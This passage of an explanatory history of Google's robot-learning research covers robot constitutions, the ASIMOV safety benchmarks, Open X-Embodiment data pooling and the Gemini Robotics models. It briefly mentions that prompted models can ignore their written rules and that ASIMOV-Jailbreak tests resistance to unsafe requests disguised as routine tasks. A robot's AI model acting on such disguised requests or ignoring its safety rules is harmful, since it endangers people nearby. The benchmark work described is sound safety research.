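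Ahn and colleagues concede that putting rules in a prompt cannot guarantee that the model will follow them and that some unsafe tasks will pass the filter, so people still have to supervise the robots. The physical safeguards did not depend on the language model. A robot paused if the force on its joints exceeded a limit, and anyone could disable it with a stop button, regardless of its rule about protecting its own existence. Unless barriers closed off the area, at least one person had to keep all the robots in sight. Staff also removed dangerous objects from the rooms beforehand.

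### Constitutions made from pictures

Nine handwritten rules cannot cover everything that might go wrong in a kitchen. Sermanet and colleagues, two of whom had worked on AutoRT, had models write the rules instead. They started with frames from videos of everyday tasks, recorded by single-arm mobile robots and by people wearing head cameras. The description of the robots fits the Everyday Robots machines.

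A VLM takes a harmless frame and suggests a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, which an image generator then makes. The VLM generates several situations for the new picture, writes good, bad and neutral instructions for each, and drafts rules that would prevent the bad ones. The situation matters because picking up the chainsaw may be right for a demolition robot and wrong for a robot butler clearing the table. The researchers assemble the drafted rules into constitutions, one of which has 384 rules.

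A robot's model can then check an instruction against such a constitution. In one example, the instruction was to leave a kitchen with the stove still on. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro found a violation, cited the rule on fire hazards and proposed turning the stove off first.

The same process produced the ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether models recognise undesirable instructions. Besides the altered pictures, it has text scenarios based on hospital injury reports, such as slicing carrots on a mandoline without the guard, and a set of ethical dilemmas, some from science fiction. Since a model can often spot a bad instruction without the picture, the researchers also photographed scenes by hand and paired them with questions that depend on what the picture shows, such as whether to put paper or a finger under an object.

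The score is how often a model's verdicts agree with people's. The best generated constitution scored 84.3%, higher than the handwritten constitutions and models given no constitution. Automatic amendment, in which a model revised the rules to add nuance, tended to make them more general and raised one constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%.

The generated rules beat the handwritten ones, but they may have had an advantage because they came from the same process as many of the questions. The evidence is also limited, because only 2,273 of the collection's 2.9 million instructions are set aside for testing, and only 1,140 of those have human labels. Sermanet and colleagues do not propose one constitution for all robots, because laws and customs differ. They argue for written rules mainly because people can read and change them. They also found that long, detailed constitutions hold up better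 than short ones when the underlying model is compromised.

### From judging instructions to stopping a robot

Safety requires more than recognising a bad instruction, and later versions of the benchmark moved closer to what a robot has to do. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues used ASIMOV-2.0, released in 2025, to test whether models know, for example, that a box may be too heavy to lift. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots at work sites, lists the benchmark's three parts as injury risks, the limits of a particular robot body, and dangers that develop during a video. When models had to combine a robot's limits with physics and images, all the leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, broke the constraints at least 30% of the time. AutoRT's rules on weight and two-armed tasks are constraints of this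 kind.

The video part also covers timing. In an example from Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, a model is given a video of a child near an electrical outlet, identifies the risk of a shock, and gives 3.5 seconds as the last moment to intervene.

ASIMOV-Agentic, released in July 2026 with Gemini Robotics 2, tests the embodied reasoning model, which plans a robot's work and passes each step to a VLA. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), the test measures whether this model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when unsure. AutoRT's filter had much the same options: run the task, reject it or give it to a human operator.

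The new reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, also does part of the supervisor's job. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that it stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and lets it resume only once the area is clear. It beat its predecessor and other leading models at detecting people and following safety instructions. Unlike a force limit or a stop button, this safeguard works only if the model detects the person. Google DeepMind had cautioned that the same function in the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5 was "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

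In November 2026 Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, an open-source test of whether robots resist unsafe requests disguised as routine tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026).

### Does a written constitution still govern the robots?

AutoRT's constitution worked entirely through the prompt. The researchers deliberately did not train the language model for the job, so a user could change the robot's behaviour by editing a sentence, but the model could also ignore that sentence. Jindal and colleagues kept the written limits but trained models to reason about them when they appear in the system instructions, the standing text that a developer gives a model. The benchmark for following safety instructions measures how well this works. Written rules therefore remain in use, and training and tests now serve to make models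 follow them.

The broad moral code is harder to find, since neither of the two July 2026 announcements mentions a constitution or a ranked set of laws. Google DeepMind describes its approach as layers of semantic, physical and operational safeguards, none of them perfect, and compares them to slices of Swiss cheese. The rules about weight and reach are the most likely to have lasted, because every new robot body needs its own version of them.

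Someone also has to decide what a robot may do in a particular building. According to *ARC*, ASIMOV-Agentic checks a model's behaviour under test conditions, but it doesn't certify the whole system or settle what the robot is authorised to do at a particular site. In AutoRT's offices, those decisions fell to the people who set the driving boundaries, cleared away the knives and kept the robots in sight.

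## Open X-Embodiment and Gemini Robotics, from one robot to many

RT-1 and RT-2 learned to move mostly from recordings of one kind of robot, so a laboratory with a different arm would have had to collect its own recordings. In October 2023 a group of 21 institutions tried pooling theirs instead. From 2025 Google DeepMind went further with Gemini Robotics, a family of models for two-armed robots and humanoids.

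### Sixty datasets in one format

*Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) combined 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories. The collection holds more than a million episodes from 22 embodiments, or particular robot bodies with their own joints, grippers and cameras. These bodies include single arms, two-armed robots and four-legged ones.

The Everyday Robots machine appears in the collection as the "Google Robot". It and the xArm, a commercial robot arm, supplied the most episodes, though O'Neill and colleagues give no percentage for its share. RT-1's roughly 130,000 recordings would make up at most 13% of the total. Most of the pooled skills involve picking up and placing objects, as in RT-1's data.

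To train one model on all this, the researchers needed a common format. They chose one camera from each dataset, resized its images and converted the robot's commands into the seven numbers RT-2 used to control a robot's arm and gripper. They rescaled these numbers separately for each dataset before sorting them into the usual 256 bins.

The same bin can still mean different things on different robots. Bin 192, for example, is about halfway between the middle and the top of the range. It would mean a step of 2 centimetres on a hypothetical arm that moves up to 4 centimetres per step in either direction, and a speed of 10 centimetres a second on one that moves at up to 20 centimetres a second in either direction. The researchers also did not align the robots' coordinate systems, so one command could send two arms in different directions. The model receives only images and an instruction, so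 it has to infer from the images which robot it is controlling.

The seven numbers also don't cover a second arm or legs. The experiments used nine of the 22 embodiments, all with arms, because the collection was still growing.

### Gains for small datasets, losses for large ones

The team trained two models on the pooled data. RT-1-X has the same design as RT-1 and learned only from robot recordings. RT-2-X is the 55-billion-parameter version of RT-2, trained on roughly equal parts robot and web data. The team ran 3,600 trials on six robots.

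Laboratories with little data benefited most. In four of five such cases, RT-1-X succeeded more often than the method the laboratory had developed for its own robot. Across all five, its average success rate was 1.5 times that of the laboratories' methods, and also 1.5 times that of RT-1 models trained on each laboratory's data alone. The second comparison is more informative because the networks have the same design and differ only in their training data.

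With large datasets, pooling made the small model perform worse. The table's Bridge dataset was recorded on a WidowX arm, which two universities tested separately. Each model in the RT-1 column was trained only on the dataset in question.

| Test | Laboratory's own method | RT-1 | RT-1-X | RT-2-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, at Stanford | 13% | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| Bridge, at Berkeley | 13% | 30% | 27% | 30% |
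| RT-1's tasks, at Google | – | 92% | 73% | 91% |

On the Everyday Robots machine, adding other robots' data lowered RT-1-X's success rate by 19 percentage points. O'Neill and colleagues attribute the drop to underfitting, meaning a network of RT-1's size is too small to learn so many robots' behaviour at once. They write that the larger RT-2-X outperforms RT-1, but their table shows this only at Stanford. RT-2-X is also about 1,600 times larger than RT-1 and was trained on web data, so these results cannot show how much the pooled data helped it.

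### Learning a skill from another robot's arm

RT-2 and RT-2-X can be compared more directly because they are the same size and were both trained on web data. The researchers tested them on the Everyday Robots machine, using tasks whose objects and skills appear in the Bridge dataset but not in that robot's recordings. They also repeated RT-2's tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and settings.

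| Model | Skills from Bridge | Unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and settings |
|---|---|---|
| RT-2, 55 billion parameters | 27.3% | 62% |
| RT-2-X, 55 billion | 75.8% | 61% |
| RT-2-X, 55 billion, without Bridge | 42.8% | 54% |
| RT-2-X, 5 billion, with recent images | 44.4% | 52% |
| RT-2-X, 5 billion, current image only | 14.5% | 30% |
| RT-2-X, 5 billion, with recent images, no pretraining | 0% | 1% |

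The pooled data nearly tripled the success rate on the borrowed skills. Removing the Bridge dataset lowered the rate by 33 points, good evidence that the robot had learned from the WidowX recordings. The rate was still higher than RT-2's, so the other datasets probably helped too. Pooling made no difference on unfamiliar objects and places, presumably because RT-2 had already learned from web data most of what other robots' recordings could add.

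Tests of the smaller models show that pooled robot data could not replace web pretraining. Co-fine-tuning on web data mattered much less. Without co-fine-tuning, a 5-billion-parameter model scored 48.7% on the borrowed skills and 47% on the other tests, compared with 44.4% and 52% with it. O'Neill and colleagues see a conflict with the RT-2 results and suggest that their more varied robot data explains it. But the RT-2 paper also reported a gap of only two points at this size, so the two sets of results may conflict very little.

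The study did not test any robot that was missing from the training data, and it gives no rule for predicting when pooling will help. A laboratory with an unusual robot therefore could not tell from these results whether the pooled data was worth using.

### Gemini Robotics: a reasoning model and an action model

In March 2025 Google DeepMind introduced two models built on Gemini 2.0, its general-purpose AI model. Gemini Robotics-ER (short for "embodied reasoning") is a VLM specialised in reasoning about space, objects and plans. Gemini Robotics is a VLA that builds on Gemini Robotics-ER.

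The Gemini Robotics VLA keeps RT-2's central idea of teaching a model with general knowledge to produce robot movements. RT-2 was slow because its language model generated every command itself. The newer model divides the work between a large model, which interprets the images and the instruction, and a fast action decoder on the robot. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes the resulting movements as smooth and reactive.

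After further training on particular tasks, the model could fold an origami fox and play a game of cards. It could learn new short tasks from as few as 100 demonstrations, not many fewer than the average of about 175 per instruction in RT-1's dataset. But the tasks were harder, and a developer could now add one to a finished model without first recording a dataset the size of RT-1's.

The reasoning model took over part of what value functions did in SayCan. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.0 to find a spill and "what can be used to clean it up", it marked both the spill and a towel. The ER version can also predict a grasp from above, as a point in the image and a gripper angle. However, finding the towel does not show whether the robot will succeed, which a value function estimates.

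Robotics training improved Gemini Robotics-ER's ability to point at things. On a test of pointing to parts of objects, such as a handle, it was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 46.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model it came from. It scored 45.0% at pointing to free space in a room, while Molmo, a VLM that specialises in pointing, scored 63.8%.

The team also released ERQA, a benchmark of 400 multiple-choice questions about spatial reasoning, movement and tasks. The best Gemini 2.0 model answered 48.3% correctly, or 54.8% when told to reason step by step. Some of the benchmark's images come from Open X-Embodiment.

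*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) groups this first VLA with the models trained on a single embodiment, since it was trained on the two-armed ALOHA robot. Google DeepMind had adapted it to a pair of Franka arms and to Apollo, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik, but each version could do little beyond variations of the tasks it had learned.

### Reasoning before each movement

Version 1.5, released in September 2025, can control all three robots with the same parameters. It also writes out its reasoning before the robot moves. If a person asks a robot to pack a suitcase for London, the work proceeds in four stages.

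1. The reasoning model checks the weather forecast and the travel itinerary, with the user's permission, and decides which clothes to pack.
2. It sends the VLA an instruction such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage".
3. The VLA breaks this into steps that take a few seconds each, such as picking up the jacket from the wardrobe.
4. It can carry out each step directly or first describe a smaller movement in words, such as moving the gripper to the left. The written thought then becomes part of the input from which the model produces the movement.

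The reasoning model detects success and determines when to send the next instruction. RT-2 had tried a simple form of written planning but reported no success rate for it. This time the team measured the effect and found that the robots made considerably more progress on tasks with several steps, such as sorting clothes by colour, when thinking was switched on. The researchers attribute this to turning a long instruction into small steps, which draws on what the model has already learned about language and images and leaves a simpler problem for the part that produces movement.

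The team scored progress through a task, so a robot could earn credit without finishing it. In each comparison, they alternated between the models on the same robot so that a change in lighting or a worn gripper wouldn't favour one of them. Over 90% of the trials during development ran in simulation, and the team checked that models ranked similarly there and on real robots.

### Motion transfer

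The other new method in version 1.5 is motion transfer, a model design and training recipe that aligns data from different robot bodies and extracts what their movements have in common. To measure its effect, the researchers compared models trained on one robot's data, on all the robots' data, and on all the robots' data with motion transfer. The benefit depended on how much data a robot had.

| Robot | Its own data | Effect of adding other robots' data | Effect of motion transfer |
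|---|---|---|---|
| ALOHA | Large amount | Small | Clear gain |
| Two Franka arms | Moderate amount | Gain | Further gain |
| Apollo humanoid | Little | Largest gain | Smaller gain |

The pattern resembles the Open X-Embodiment results, in which robots with little data gained the most and those with plenty gained only with a better model. The result for Apollo is a reason for caution about using one model for every robot. The researchers suggest that motion transfer may work less well between bodies as different as a humanoid and a pair of arms.

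Some skills did transfer from one robot to another. ALOHA could perform tasks that people had demonstrated only on the Franka arms, and both the Franka arms and Apollo could perform tasks demonstrated only on ALOHA. Models trained on a single robot did poorly on such tasks. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports complete successes on these tasks as well as partial progress.

### From three robots to unfamiliar ones

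Gemini Robotics 1.5 controlled only a humanoid's upper body, but Gemini Robotics 2 also controls the legs. In one demonstration, Apollo 2 walked to a table, picked up a watering can, carried it to some shelves and bent down to put it in a bin. The model can also use the robot's five-fingered hands to tie knots and seal a plastic bag.

A smaller version, On-Device 2, runs on the robot's own computer and uses motion transfer. According to Parada, developers can adapt it to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. The demonstrations used Dexmate and Trossen robots and the SO101, all with very different shapes and sensors. They address adaptation to new robots, which Open X-Embodiment did not test, but Parada's announcement gives no success rates for those robots.

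The accompanying reasoning model, ER 2, can direct tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. To do this, it has to detect when each step has ended. Hansen and Xu report 91.3% accuracy at finding key moments, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. ER 2 can also coordinate different machines, such as an Apollo 2 and a pair of Franka arms, so that one hands work to the other.

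Parada told The Next Web that the aim was an "intelligence layer that can be used by every robot". Everyday Robots had designed its own robot and software together. Google DeepMind now develops the models and relies on partners, including Apptronik, Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots, for much of the hardware.

### Sorting brackets for Mercedes-Benz

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the current VLA on November 10, 2026. Google DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks, including tying bows on gift boxes and transferring liquid with a pipette. Its success rates were 30% to 100% higher than an earlier model's, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster.

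Those percentages are relative and hide large differences between tasks. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 lists some individual results in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). Success at closing a toolbox lid rose from 0% to 93%, at taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table from 29% to 75%, and at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush from 0% to 52%. RT-2 had done poorly with tools, so the sweeping result is progress, but the robot still fails at that task about half the time.

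The trial with Mercedes-Benz ran on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2 robots took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. The reasoning model tracked the job while version 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The reported success rate was 96%.

Google DeepMind calls the trial a proof of concept. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the company did not disclose the number of attempts, how long the task took or the pace of the line. The number of attempts affects how precisely the success rate can be estimated. If the robots succeeded 48 times out of 50, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 87%, whereas with 960 successes out of 1,000 it would almost certainly be above 94%.

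It is also unclear whether a success means one bracket or a complete container. If it means one bracket and each container holds a hypothetical ten, the robot would fill only about two thirds of the containers without a mistake, assuming errors are independent. A factory would then need a person or another machine to check the robot's work.

The 96% is hard to compare with SayCan's 60% in a real office kitchen because SayCan was tested on many different requests, while the Mercedes-Benz robots repeated one job with similar parts. The trial shows that a general model can be useful in a factory, which is an easier place to start than the homes and offices that Everyday Robots was aiming for.

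### The old machines, the recordings and the people

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* lists ALOHA, the Franka arms and Apollo as the sources of its robot data, but not the Everyday Robots machine. Parada's announcement of Gemini Robotics 2 does not mention Everyday Robots either. X says the old hardware still supports robotics research, without naming the projects that use it.

The recordings could have entered the training data by another route, because Open X-Embodiment is public and version 1.5 also learned from public text, images and video. But the description of the training data does not mention Open X-Embodiment. The documented link is through ERQA, which uses some Open X-Embodiment images to test models, but those images may show other robots.

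In July 2026 Apptronik opened a 90,000-square-foot "Robot Park" in Austin, Texas, where Apollo 2 robots collect real-world data for training humanoids with Google DeepMind, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot ‘Robot Park’*. The park has much the same purpose as RT-1's robot classrooms.

Twelve of SayCan's 45 authors appear in the credits for Gemini Robotics 2, including Carolina Parada, Kanishka Rao and Anthony Brohan, who is listed first on the RT-1 and RT-2 papers. Only five SayCan authors listed Everyday Robots as their affiliation, so at least seven of the twelve came from elsewhere, mostly Google's research groups.

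Alex Herzog, the only RT-1 author from Everyday Robots, moved to Google DeepMind, where O'Neill and colleagues list him in October 2023. He is not named in the 2026 credits, but the credits also include thanks to unnamed team members.

The same 2023 list places Karol Hausman and Brian Ichter, two more of SayCan's authors, at Google DeepMind. In 2024 they left to help found Physical Intelligence, which develops general-purpose models for robots, including π0.
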